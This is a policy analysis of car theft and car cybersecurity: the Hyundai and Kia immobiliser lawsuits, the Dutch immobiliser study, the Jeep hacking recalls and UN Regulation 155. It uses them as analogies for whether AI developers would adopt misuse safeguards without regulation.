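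Recalls over hacking did not become common. The second came within weeks and covered the 7,810 Jeep Renegades that Fiat Chrysler had missed, as Fortune (2015) reported that September. In March 2016 the FBI's internet crime centre published advice on how to check whether a car was subject to a cybersecurity recall (IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*), as though more would follow. Yet as of late 2026 the American total still appears to be two, both from 2015 and both for the same family of radios. An obscure recall may have been overlooked, and the number depends on the definition. Control Global, a trade publication, has a column that counts any electronic fault affecting a system's reliability as a cyber incident, malicious or not. That definition would include the 2024 recall of 144,500 Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze, and presumably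 many others.

Two recalls in eleven years could mean that cars became much harder to hack, or that manufacturers now repair weaknesses with ordinary software updates and, like Fiat Chrysler's committee, do not consider them defects. Outsiders cannot tell whether a firm fixed a flaw in a week or left it open for eighteen months unless a researcher publishes the flaw or a criminal exploits it.

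## Car theft and immobilisers, the closest comparison to misuse

Only the two researchers seem to have exploited the weakness in the Jeep, but thieves across the United States exploited the lack of immobilisers in Hyundai and Kia cars for years. Without an immobiliser, a thief who forces the ignition lock can start the engine. Between 2011 and 2022, the two companies sold Americans millions of cars without one.

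Car theft is the best test among the car cases of how firms respond to misuse, because criminals used working cars and hurt many strangers. In Minneapolis alone, police linked stolen Hyundais and Kias to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 road accidents in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The safeguard, an immobiliser, was also cheap and had been on the market since about 1990.

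In one respect, car theft is an easier test of customer pressure than AI misuse is, because the first victim is usually the car's owner, who has a reason to want a car that is hard to steal. If customer pressure did not get immobilisers into these cars, it is even less likely to make AI developers pay for safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

### What a mandate achieved in Europe

In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that required an immobiliser in every new passenger car sold from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, the economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used the directive as a natural experiment, a comparison in which a rule or an accident, not the researcher, decides who gets the treatment. The effect of a security device is normally hard to measure because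 well-protected cars also tend to be newer and more expensive. Here a car's protection depended on when it was built, not on how attractive it was to thieves.

Van Ours and Vollaard obtained records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. For 24 models, they calculated how often thieves took cars of each age in each year. Immobilisers became standard at different times for different models, such as 1995 for the Volkswagen Golf and 1998 for the Renault Clio. This allowed the researchers to compare protected and unprotected cars while accounting for differences between models, ages and years.

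A thief who cannot start a new Clio may take an old one instead, and ignoring this displacement would make immobilisers look more useful than they are. The economists therefore compared thefts of older, unprotected cars before and after protected versions of the same model went on sale. Thefts of the older cars rose, which is consistent with thieves switching, although the estimate is imprecise. In the 2013 working paper, they estimated that theft fell by 72% for protected cars and rose by 26% for older ones, leaving a net reduction of 46%.

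*The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, gives a net reduction of 40%. The gap between this and the working paper's figure is probably smaller than it looks, because the working paper reports differences in logarithms directly as percentages, which overstates large falls. A difference of −0.46 corresponds to a fall of 1 − e^(−0.46), or 37%, which is close to the published figure.

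Before the directive, thieves took about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year, and a car lasted about 14.5 years. A 40% reduction in theft therefore prevents 0.5% × 40% × 14.5 = 2.9 thefts for every 100 cars, or one for every 34. Each immobiliser cost at most €50, so preventing one theft cost at most 34 × €50 = €1,700. The working paper cites estimates that a theft costs society between €5,000 and €12,000, three to seven times as much.

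Drivers did not demand immobilisers even though they were a good buy. Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because people neglect precautions against rare events. The average American household suffers a vehicle theft once in 170 years, so most buyers never learn from experience. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on customer pressure, because drivers did not demand the device even though it protects the person who pays for it.

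The immobiliser worked best on cheap cars, where it reduced theft about twice as much as on more expensive ones. Police likewise said it deterred joyriders more than professionals, who could steal the key or tow the car away. Thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way round it. AI filters may also stop amateurs more reliably than experts.

### America without a mandate

Australia required immobilisers in new cars from 2001 and Canada from 2007, but the United States never did. Its federal theft standard sets minimum requirements and lets manufacturers choose the device. This approach dates to 1968, when the regulator feared that a narrow standard would discourage new ideas, according to Judge Bade's dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), a federal appeal over the thefts.

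The figures on how manufacturers used that freedom come from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which collects insurers' claims data. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2024) report them. The percentages are shares of models, not of cars sold.

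| Model year | Hyundai and Kia models with a standard immobiliser | Other makes |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17% | 92% |
| 2015 | 26% | 96% |
| 2022 | 84% | 96% |

The right-hand column supports the view that firms will adopt a sensible safeguard without a rule. By 2011 nearly all the other makes had adopted immobilisers, which the United States did not require. But foreign rules probably helped, because a carmaker that had to design an immobiliser for Europe could put it into its American cars at little extra cost. Adoption in the United States was also slow. By 2010, two decades after the device appeared, about a third of the cars on American roads had one, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands.

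The middle column shows the weakness of relying on the market. Hyundai and Kia trailed the industry in fitting immobilisers for more than a decade, although they had the technology. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) says that the same models had immobilisers in Canada and Europe. This is consistent with the prediction that a manufacturer will install a safeguard where the law requires it and omit it elsewhere. Other differences between the markets might have played a part, and Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, says that the companies also fitted the device in Mexico. But the Canadian comparison holds the firm, the model and the year constant, which few comparisons of legal regimes can do. It is evidence of what the companies did and does not measure how many thefts Canada avoided, though a thief could not have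 started the Canadian cars by the method that spread in the United States.

Adam Romney, a lawyer for some of the insurers, told an appeal court that the Korean parent companies had deliberately chosen a design for the American market only, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Demand Inclusion of Kia, Hyundai Parents in Theft Suits* (2025). No trial has tested this allegation.

Even Hyundai and Kia, which lagged behind other manufacturers, were adding immobilisers before the scandal without a rule requiring them. The share of their models with immobilisers rose from 26% in 2015 to 84% in 2022. But cars sold without them stay on the road for years. If American cars last about as long as Dutch ones, some of those sold without immobilisers in 2022 will still be in use in the mid-2030s.

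High average security across an industry protects strangers less than it seems to, because thieves choose which cars to steal. Van Ours and Vollaard warned in 2013 that immobilisers might work less well in countries that left them optional, because thieves there could switch to unprotected cars. People who want to misuse AI can likewise choose the least protected models.

### The theft wave

In 2019 insurers received about as many theft claims for Hyundais and Kias as for other makes, fewer than three for every 1,000 insured cars. The weakness had been there for years but had cost owners and insurers little extra, so insurers had no obvious reason to charge more for these cars and buyers had no reason to avoid them.

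This changed once thieves shared their method. In late 2020, according to the law firm Dechert, teenagers calling themselves the "Kia Boyz" began to post videos that showed how to steal the cars with a screwdriver and a USB cable. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thefts of the two makes rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022. Nationally, theft claims for these makes reached 11.7 per 1,000 insured cars a year in the second half of 2023, more than 11 times the rate in early 2020 and eight times that of other makes. For the most vulnerable cars, the rate sometimes exceeded 35.

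A firm that chose safeguards based on past losses would have concluded in 2019 that it did not need immobilisers. The risk had been stable because few people knew how easy the cars were to steal, and one set of videos changed that. Misuse of AI models could jump in the same way, since a jailbreak can spread online just as quickly.

The Highway Loss Data Institute first reported the increase in December 2021. Hyundai and Kia launched a remedy 14 months later, in February 2023, and fitted immobilisers as standard to all their 2023 models. Brian O'Hara, the police chief of Minneapolis, said that the manufacturers' "lack of urgency and their desire to save money" had prolonged the crisis.

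### How well the software update worked

The remedy was a free software update that lets the engine start only with a key in the ignition. It takes effect when the driver locks the car with the remote control. Owners also get a window sticker to warn thieves. About a fifth of the affected cars lacked the alarm system that the update relies on, so the companies offered a metal sleeve that protects the ignition lock for those cars.

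Huang tested the update using lists from the carmakers that identified every eligible car and when it had received the software. Huang matched these lists with insurers' claims for 2023 and compared cars with and without the update. The comparison used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to account for the car's model and age, the month, the state, how crowded the area was, and the driver's age, sex and marital status. A later bulletin, *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2025), added the data for 2024.

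| Updated cars compared with others | Claims in 2023 | Claims in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft claims of all kinds | 53% lower | 46% lower |
| Thefts of the whole car | 64% lower | 52% lower |
| Vandalism claims | 61% higher | 50% higher |
| Eligible Hyundais updated by the end of the period | 30% | 41% |

Vandalism probably rose because thieves broke a window or damaged the steering column before they found that the car would not start. Such damage costs much less than the theft of the car.

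The comparison is weaker than the Dutch one because owners decided whether to get the update. The figures overstate its effect if careful owners were more likely to get it, and understate it if owners who had already suffered a break-in were more likely to. Displacement is also a problem, because a thief who sees the sticker and steals another Hyundai instead widens the gap in theft rates between updated and other cars without reducing the total number of thefts.

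The later bulletin suggests that the update was not the main reason thefts fell. By December 2024 theft claims for eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their mid-2023 peak. If 41% of the Hyundais had the update and it cut their claims by 46%, it would have reduced claims for the whole group by only about 19%. Claims also fell for cars without the update, which is why the gap narrowed. The fad may have passed, or thieves may have given up on both makes because they could not tell which cars had the software. In the second case, the update also protected cars that did not have it.

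Owners were slow to get the update. Nearly eleven months after its launch, 30% of eligible Hyundais and 28% of eligible Kias had it. The carmakers reported about 60% by July 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the insurers' count of 41% for Hyundai five months later. In the Jeep recall, Fiat Chrysler reported that 80% of the cars had been fixed within a year. The comparison is rough, because Jeep owners could install the software themselves from a USB drive, and Hyundai and Kia ran a service campaign without the same official supervision as a recall.

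The state attorneys general said thieves could also get round the software update. *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus* (Dura, 2025) describes a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after the update.

### What the omission cost the companies

Owners were the first to win compensation. In October 2023 James Selna, a federal judge in California, gave preliminary approval to a class settlement covering more than 9 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2023) put its value at $200 million, of which up to $145 million would go to drivers. The full $200 million comes to about $22 a car, less than half the price of an immobiliser. Two owners objected that the settlement shortchanged people whose cars had not been stolen, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*). The owners in this class did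 better than the plaintiffs in *Flynn*, who could not point to any thefts or break-ins.

The states settled with Hyundai and Kia in December 2025. The coalition included 35 attorneys general by Minnesota's count and 36 by California's. The companies agreed to offer the metal sleeve for every affected car, including those that had already received the software, and to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States. They estimated that the repairs could cost more than $500 million. The cash payments were small, at up to $4.5 million for owners and $4.5 million for the states' investigation costs.

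The promise to fit immobilisers works like a mandate for two companies, but both had already made the device standard before they made the promise. The repairs matter more, but owners have only a year from the date of their notice to book one. If as few owners respond as did to the software update, the companies will spend far less than $500 million.

Insurers have the largest claim. About 200 of them want to recover more than $1 billion that they paid to policyholders, using subrogation, which lets an insurer take over the legal claim of a customer it has compensated. The carmakers objected that insurers had collected premiums precisely to bear the risk of theft. Selna let the case proceed in November 2023, finding it plausible that the lack of anti-theft devices had made the thefts foreseeable (Insurance Journal, 2023). A test case by State Automobile Mutual was due before a jury in May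 2026, according to *Insurer Rips Hyundai's Early Exit Bid In Theft Bellwether Trial* (Chiem, 2026). The insurers were still seeking that amount in September 2026, according to *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026).

That month the insurers won an appeal that shows how a company's structure can keep it out of court. The Korean parents argued that American courts had no power over them because they transferred ownership of the cars to their American subsidiaries at the port in Korea. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*, explains that shipping records named the parents as shippers and that the parents had sent more than 70% of their US-bound cars through California. The court also relied on their decision to leave immobilisers out of American cars while fitting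 them in Canada. It sent one part of the question back to the lower court, so the parents may still avoid the suit.

Insurers are unusually good plaintiffs because they have a record of every claim they paid and can combine thousands of losses that would be too small to sue over individually. Most victims of AI-assisted fraud have no insurer to do this for them.

Fitting immobilisers to 9 million cars at €50 each would have cost €450 million, or roughly half a billion dollars. The consumer and state settlements come to about $709 million if every owner gets the repair. If 40% do, repairs would cost about $200 million and the total would be about $409 million, less than the cost of the immobilisers. If the insurers also recovered $1 billion, the total could reach $1.7 billion. Even then, a company deciding in 2011 would have expected to save money by leaving out the device unless it thought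 the chance of such a theft wave was above about 30%. These sums leave out lost sales, the software campaign, legal fees and what the cities received, so the true cost was higher. But most of it came more than a decade after the first of these cars went on sale, so it would have counted for less in the original decision.

### Do carmakers owe care to a thief's victims?

Seventeen cities and towns in seven states sued Hyundai and Kia over the cost of policing the thefts and repairing the damage. Their case is the closest to an AI misuse claim, because criminals directly caused the losses and the plaintiffs were not the companies' customers. To sue for negligence, they had to show that the carmakers owed them a duty of care.

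Hyundai told the Ninth Circuit that the cities wanted to impose "a duty to the world" (Eslinger, 2025, *'There Is No Duty To The World,' Hyundai Tells 9th Circ*). The carmakers argued that a company must protect people from third-party criminals only if it has a special relationship with them, as a hospital does with its patients. In June 2025 the court rejected this argument by two votes to one for the claims under Wisconsin and Ohio law.

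Wisconsin law is nearly the opposite of Hyundai's slogan. The state's courts have long held that everyone owes a duty "to the world at large" to avoid foreseeable harm, and a special relationship only raises the standard of care. In Ohio, the judges relied on a 2002 case in which the state's supreme court let Cincinnati sue gun manufacturers. The cities were suing over a company's duty to take care in designing and selling its own products. The judges distinguished this duty, which doesn't require a special relationship, from a duty to control criminals, which usually does.

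The ruling has limited force because it is not precedent and the judges had to assume that the cities' allegations were true, so they did not decide whether the carmakers had been careless. The Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider the ruling in August 2025 (Curley, 2025, *Hyundai, Kia Can't Get Rehearing On Cities' Car Theft MDL*).

New York law was less clear. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, had held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to relatives of people killed with guns, because a defendant generally need not control what others do. But the cities, unlike the plaintiffs in *Hamilton*, claimed that the product itself was defective. The Ninth Circuit therefore certified a question to the Court of Appeals, asking it to decide whether the manufacturers owed New York's municipalities a duty of reasonable care in designing, making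 and distributing their cars. The Court of Appeals agreed in September to consider the question, in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the New York judges not to base a duty on foreseeability alone. Shapiro and Ketcham also backed the carmakers in *Brief for the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellants*. The Chamber's objection has force, because makers of ladders, knives and spray paint can all foresee that criminals will use their products. If that were enough, each would owe care to anyone a criminal might hurt. Cities also fund their police through taxes, and a manufacturer could hardly predict the bill if it had to reimburse them whenever a crime wave involved its product.

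The best reply is that courts can limit liability through what they count as careless. A ladder maker has no cheap way to stop burglars, while these carmakers could have fitted a €50 device that they already put into the same models in Canada. Courts could then recognise the duty and still reject most claims. But courts usually decide whether a firm was careless only after years of expensive evidence-gathering, so firms may pay to settle even poor claims. Litigation is hard on plaintiffs too. In the summer of 2025, Selna held five cities in contempt for defying his order to give the carmakers information, according to Columbia Gorge News.

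Judge Bade would have thrown out the negligence claims for a different reason. Under US Supreme Court decisions, if a federal safety standard deliberately gives manufacturers a choice of devices, state courts may not penalise them for choosing one over another. She thought the theft standard was such a rule and that the cities were in effect demanding immobilisers. The majority declined to consider the point. If she is right, a lenient federal standard can leave strangers worse off than no standard, because it blocks the lawsuit without requiring the safeguard.

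The New York court never answered the question, because the case settled by early April 2026. *Hamilton* remains the nearest guide there, and it favours manufacturers. *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (2026), a post on the local blog Tony's Kansas City that quotes the television station KSHB, says that Kansas City's settlement is part of a nationwide agreement and that the money will go to the city's violence prevention fund. The city did not disclose the amount. Firms elsewhere cannot see what the cities' claims were worth, so they have little to go on when estimating what leaving out a safeguard might cost them.

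## From voluntary principles to mandatory vehicle cybersecurity

Hyundai and Kia fitted immobilisers in Canada, where the law required them, and left them out of the same models in the United States. Rules on car hacking allow a similar comparison across the whole industry. For years, governments only gave carmakers advice on protecting cars from hackers. From 2022 the European Union and several other jurisdictions made such protection a condition of sale, while the United States still only gave advice.

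### What carmakers did without a rule

In February 2015, Senator Edward Markey published *Tracking and Hacking*, a summary of carmakers' replies to his questions about hacking. Of the sixteen companies that replied, only two could describe a way to detect an attack on a car and respond while it was happening. The replies were self-reported, so the true position may have been worse. A carmaker that cannot detect attacks also lacks the figures to persuade its managers to spend more on security.

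On 21 July 2015, the day *Wired* published its story about the Jeep, Markey introduced the Security and Privacy in Your Car Act. The bill would have directed NHTSA to require protection against unauthorised access to a car's electronic controls and driving data, according to ProPublica's *SPY Car Act of 2015* (2015). Its loose standard, "reasonable measures to protect against hacking attacks", was close to what negligence law already requires (quoted in Inside Privacy's *Senators reintroduce cybersecurity legislation for cars and planes*). NHTSA would have had three years to write the rules and carmakers two more to comply, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Senator Markey Introduces the SPY Car Act to Regulate Automotive Cybersecurity*. If Congress had passed the bill that summer, it would have applied to new cars from about 2020, two years before the EU's rule.

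The Senate took no further action on the bill. Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal reintroduced it in March 2017, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists that version as dead. ProPublica's *SPY Car Act of 2019* (2019) shows that a third version, introduced in July 2019, went to the same committee. None of the three bills became law, although the Jeep hack had led to a recall in two days.

The industry also acted voluntarily to share information about threats. Dark Reading's *Automobile Industry Gears Up For Cyber-Threat Intel-Sharing* reports that two trade associations began planning a centre for this in July 2014, so the Jeep hack a year later cannot have prompted it. Fourteen carmakers formally set up the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center in August 2015, according to its leaflet for prospective members (Auto-ISAC, 2024). Its platform went live the following January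 (ISAO Standards Organization). This fits the prediction that firms will adopt cheap safeguards without a mandate. Sharing information costs little and helps every member, since a serious attack on one make could put buyers off connected cars in general. But a company can belong to the centre and still leave a known weakness unfixed.

NHTSA published its first set of recommendations in 2016 and a second, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, in 2022. The second edition has 45 general recommendations and 25 technical ones, one of which is to keep components with wireless connections separate from the brakes and steering, which Fiat Chrysler had failed to do in the Jeep. Manufacturers decide "whether and, if so, how" to apply any of them.

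Thirty-eight companies, associations and individuals had responded to the agency's request for comments on a draft, and several wanted more precise wording. NHTSA accepted some suggestions but declined to define terms such as "end-of-life" and "state of the art", because it reasonably wanted to avoid implying any limit on a manufacturer's legal duty to report safety defects. It also ruled that retrieving forensic data, the records that show whether and how someone attacked a car, was outside the document's scope. Markey's survey had found that carmakers were weak at detecting attacks.

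Britain took a similar approach. The Department for Transport's *The key principles of vehicle cyber security for connected and automated vehicles* (2017) lists eight principles, including personal accountability for security at board level, support over a vehicle's lifetime and the ability to recover forensic evidence. Several use the word "must", but they were guidance, so companies could ignore them without breaking the law.

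### What the industry's own security staff reported

Ponemon Institute's *Securing the Modern Vehicle* (2019), a survey from early that year, gives some idea of how far the industry had taken up the advice. It covered 593 people around the world, at carmakers and suppliers, whose work included building or assessing the security of car components.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation has no established product cybersecurity programme or team | 30% (carmakers 18%, suppliers 41%) |
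| It tests half or less of its automotive technology for weaknesses | 63% (25% test none) |
| They do not feel empowered to raise security concerns | 69% |
| Pressure to meet deadlines is among the top four causes of weaknesses | 71% |
| Insecure technology has led to delayed or missed release dates | 67% |
| Insecure technology has led to regulatory impacts, sanctions or fines | 5% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the dispute over voluntary pressure. Poor security affected staff mostly by causing delays, and they most often blamed it on haste. Hardly anyone had seen a regulator do anything about it. In January 2016, SAE International, an engineers' association that writes industry standards, had published a guidebook telling firms to consider security from the start of a design. Three years later, only 47% of respondents said their organisation looked for weaknesses during design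 or development.

These are opinions, and the sponsors had an interest in them. Synopsys (2019), which released the survey with SAE, sold software-testing tools, and the recommendations include buying them. The 21% figure for security-related recalls is also hard to believe as it stands, because American regulators have apparently overseen only two recalls over hacking. Respondents may have counted recalls of parts between suppliers and carmakers, or recalls for other kinds of security fault, and several may have worked for the same company. The finding that 30% had no security team is more reliable, because staff who work on security should know whether their employer has one.

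### How UN Regulation 155 works

*UN Regulation No. 155* (R155; Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) turned much of this advice into conditions of sale. A carmaker has to satisfy an approval authority first about the company and then about each type of vehicle.

The company needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities through which it finds and deals with threats. The system must cover development, production and the years after production ends. The authority examines the documents and can interview staff. The certificate lasts up to three years, but the authority can withdraw it sooner if the company stops meeting the requirements.

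For each vehicle type, the carmaker must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers risks from suppliers' parts. It must consider every threat listed in the regulation's annex, including employees abusing their access to the company's servers, viruses on USB sticks, and tampering with remote keys and immobilisers. The carmaker must protect against each risk it identifies, using either the measures in the annex or equally effective ones, and test the result.

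The authority checks the paperwork and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the carmaker rated as high. It may run these tests jointly with the carmaker. It must refuse approval if the assessment is incomplete, if protection is missing, if the carmaker did too little testing or if it has not supplied enough information for the authority to judge. In the United States, a carmaker can benefit from missing information because NHTSA has to prove a defect before it can force a recall, whereas under R155 the carmaker cannot sell the car until it has supplied the information.

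The carmaker's duties continue after sale. It must monitor cars on the road for attacks, record data for investigating those attacks, and deal with serious weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year it must report to the authority on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. These duties end only when the last vehicle of the type is off the road.

R155 might have made a difference in the Jeep case. The annex lists "superfluous internet ports left open" and accepting information from an untrusted source, and the Jeep's radio had both problems. Fiat Chrysler knew of the open port for eighteen months before it told the regulator. Under R155 it would have had to send the authority at least one report in that time. The regulation does not specify whether eighteen months is a reasonable time to fix older cars.

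R155 does not tell carmakers which technology to use, which answers the objection that regulating safeguards would write outdated techniques into law. For technical detail, firms can use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard for cybersecurity engineering agreed on by experts from 82 companies and 16 nations. The UN task force on R155 overlapped with the industry team that wrote the standard, according to Lexgo's *Why all companies should care about the UN's cybersecurity software update regulations*, and the UN's official notes on interpreting R155 refer to the standard. The drawback is that words like "appropriate" and "proportionate" give the approval authority a lot of discretion, and a carmaker could look for a lenient authority because countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals. To discourage this, each authority must describe its methods in a shared database at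 least 14 days before its first approval, and the others can object.

Germany's representatives pointed out in May 2026 that a manufacturer that ceases operations cannot carry out its duties after sale, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Stricter enforcement cannot close this gap. Liability has much the same problem with judgment-proof firms, which lack the assets to pay damages.

R155 is only a partial comparison for AI misuse. It covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit in a car's electronics, including those that enable theft, but not drivers who use a working car as a weapon. Most of the people it protects are the carmaker's customers or their passengers, whom the carmaker's concern for its reputation should protect best. If voluntary effort was inadequate even for them, it is unlikely to do better for strangers.

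### Where the rule applied in 2026

In the EU, R155 has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024, which extended it to nearly every new car. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* gives these dates and later ones for models built in small numbers. Japan also began in July 2022, with new models that can receive wireless software updates. South Korea and China wrote their own mandatory requirements, which took effect for new types in August 2025 and January 2026 respectively. India has drafted a standard modelled on R155.

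Britain left the EU before R155 took effect there, and at first accepted R155 approvals without requiring them. It has since stopped relying on its 2017 principles. A law that came into force in November 2025 made R155 compulsory for most new types from 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). Most other new cars and vans must comply a year later. The Department for Transport reported that 24 of the 30 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation supported the rule for cars, and that the only opponent was a private individual. Manufacturers objected to the timetable and won a four-month delay. Their support for the rule itself is understandable, since most had already paid to comply elsewhere and a British rule would oblige any rival that hadn't to do the same.

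The United States has no equivalent rule, but the EU's rule may have made American cars safer too, because many models sold in America share designs with European ones. In the Department for Transport's consultation paper, *GB type approval scheme*, the British government reasoned that manufacturers use the same designs for the EU and Britain, so most cars sold in Britain probably complied before any British law required it. If the EU's rule also protected American cars, a simple comparison of hacking on the two continents would understate what the rule achieved.

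The immobilisers missing from American Hyundais and Kias show that this kind of spillover can fail. It is probably more reliable for management processes than for devices, because a company can easily leave out a component but would find it awkward to run a good security department for Europe and a poor one for America.

### The models that carmakers withdrew

Some carmakers stopped selling models in the EU instead of making them comply. Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, reports that Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small city car, and the Transporter T6.1 van, and that Porsche dropped the petrol versions of the Macan, Boxster and Cayman. Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to end older models. Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, said the alternative was to install a completely new electronic architecture, which "would simply be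 too expensive".

Porsche continued to sell the cars elsewhere. It told Autocar that it would not convert the Macan's platform and that the petrol version could stay on sale for longer outside the EU (*Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*, 2023). It planned to keep building the car in Leipzig until the end of 2025 for countries without the rule, although EU customers could no longer buy it new. The petrol Cayman and Boxster also remained available in some markets, including North America (Hogg, *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models*, 2024). The theory predicts this pattern, and Hyundai and Kia followed it with immobilisers.

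It also limits how much the spillover to Britain can have achieved. Most models sold there complied because sharing a design with EU cars made compliance cheap. The petrol Macan did not comply, and Porsche expected to sell it in Britain throughout 2024. The EU's rule therefore did nothing for British buyers of cars that needed major changes to comply.

Reports exaggerated the number of withdrawals, though. Analysts at S&P Global Mobility checked nine models that the press had widely reported as withdrawn because of R155 and confirmed five: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. Their list omits the Up and the T6.1, although Volkswagen blamed the cost of compliance for both. Manufacturers may find it convenient to blame a regulation for dropping a model that was near its end anyway, or the analysts may have used a stricter test. Either way, the number is small compared with the hundreds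 of models on sale, and Mercedes-Benz told Kaufmann that the rule had no effect on its range.

S&P Global Mobility also estimated that bringing an existing model into line can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small, simple car. For the Macan, the cost must have been far higher. Porsche sold 20,117 in Europe in 2023, up to the time of Autocar's report. At that rate, it would have sold about 35,000 more from April 2024 to the end of 2025, and $1 million would have come to less than $30 a car. Porsche would hardly have given up one of its most important models in Europe to save that. Volkswagen's talk of a completely new architecture also suggests a much higher cost. Porsche had an electric Macan ready, too, and could hope that many buyers would switch to it. The EU can fine a manufacturer that defies the rule up to €30,000 a vehicle, or €600 million for 20,000 cars, which is over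 four times the most that NHTSA could collect for a related series of violations.

Manufacturers can best defend their record in the voluntary period by pointing out that the withdrawn models were old platforms near the end of their lives. Porsche had launched the Macan in 2014 and Volkswagen the Up about two years earlier. A spokeswoman for Volkswagen's van division said that the T6.1 did not justify "very high investments" when its successors were already on sale. Even a conscientious firm might refuse to rebuild the electronics of a car with a year or two left to sell. S&P Global Mobility notes that most carmakers only began to consider cybersecurity in their designs around 2016, so older platforms are weak evidence of how well firms were protecting newer ones.

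This reply is fair, but it also means that carmakers kept selling older designs for up to eight years after they began to take security seriously. Voluntary pressure seems to have changed new models but not existing ones, just as Toyota applied its pedal guideline only to full redesigns. The EU had also made allowances for older designs. For types approved before July 2024, a carmaker that could not have developed a car under a certified system only had to show that it had given security adequate consideration at the time, and it could substitute another suitable measure for one that was technically impossible. Some models failed even with these concessions. If cars last as long as they do in the Netherlands, the last petrol Macans sold abroad will be on the road until about 2040.

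A manufacturer might fail to comply because nobody kept the necessary records in 2012, so a car's withdrawal does not prove that it was easy to hack. No published test shows how well a Macan would resist a criminal. The small number of withdrawals also does not prove that carmakers had already made most of the required improvements voluntarily. They had known since at least January 2021, when R155 took effect, that the rule was coming, and they had time to upgrade the models worth keeping.

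### Whether cars are now harder to attack

Certificates and withdrawals show that the rule changed what companies do and sell, but not that criminals break into fewer cars. That is the result that matters, and it is hard to measure for several reasons.

Most cars on European roads predate R155. New types of car have had to comply since July 2022, but the rule has covered nearly every new car only since July 2024, about two and a half years. If a car lasts 14.5 years and sales are steady, roughly a sixth of the fleet dates from that later period, and some cars sold before it also comply. The rule could also increase the number of reported attacks, since it makes carmakers look for attacks that most of them could not detect in 2015. Published lists of attacks on the car industry include some that were not on cars. Of the three examples Kaufmann gives, one stopped Toyota's production through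 a supplier and another was a theft of data from Continental, a parts maker. R155 is mainly meant to protect cars, and only in the third example did hackers attack one, reaching the controls for a Tesla's horn, lights and boot.

The Dutch immobiliser study suggests a way round some of these problems. Thieves already steal cars by attacking their electronic keys, and insurers record thefts by model and year. Because the cybersecurity rule applied to new vehicle types two years before existing ones, a researcher could compare electronic thefts of cars from before and after each date, and check whether thieves had moved to older versions of the same model. This would not measure the danger that worries governments most, a single attack on thousands of cars at once. Such attacks are so rare that a few years without one would prove nothing, with or without a rule.

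### The case against a fixed standard

*To handle driverless cars, cybersecurity regulation needs a software update*, published by the American research institute Brookings, argues against binding technical standards for cybersecurity. It warns that NHTSA often takes years to write or change a safety standard, while a new weakness may need an immediate response. It adds that if every manufacturer builds to the same specification, one flaw could expose every car, and that firms that need only satisfy the regulator might lose interest in Auto-ISAC and other industry bodies.

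The worry about slowness is well founded for American rulemaking, but voluntary guidance was hardly quicker. NHTSA took 20 months to finalize its nonbinding guidance after publishing a draft in January 2021. The UN regulation can be amended, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* lists a third supplement in force by January 2025, four years after the regulation took effect. But the first supplement only clarified how the rule treated older vehicle types, so the number of supplements doesn't show that the text has kept up with hackers. To keep up, R155 relies on requiring each carmaker to keep its own risk assessment current.

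The Jeep case gives some support to the point about uniformity. Harman supplied similar radios to several carmakers, but Volkswagen's and Audi's cars were unaffected because their makers had built them differently. A rule that imposed one design would have removed that protection. R155 avoids most of this risk by letting manufacturers choose their own protections, although firms that all follow ISO/SAE 21434 and the same list of threats may still miss the same vulnerabilities.

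Mandatory rules have not obviously crowded out voluntary efforts. Drafting the UN rule and the industry standard side by side gave companies a reason to take part, since the standard would help them gain approval. UN officials later updated their interpretation notes to match the final version of the standard, ISO/SAE 21434, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs of their June 2022 meeting. Auto-ISAC was still recruiting members in 2024 and says its work covers Europe and Asia as well as the United States.

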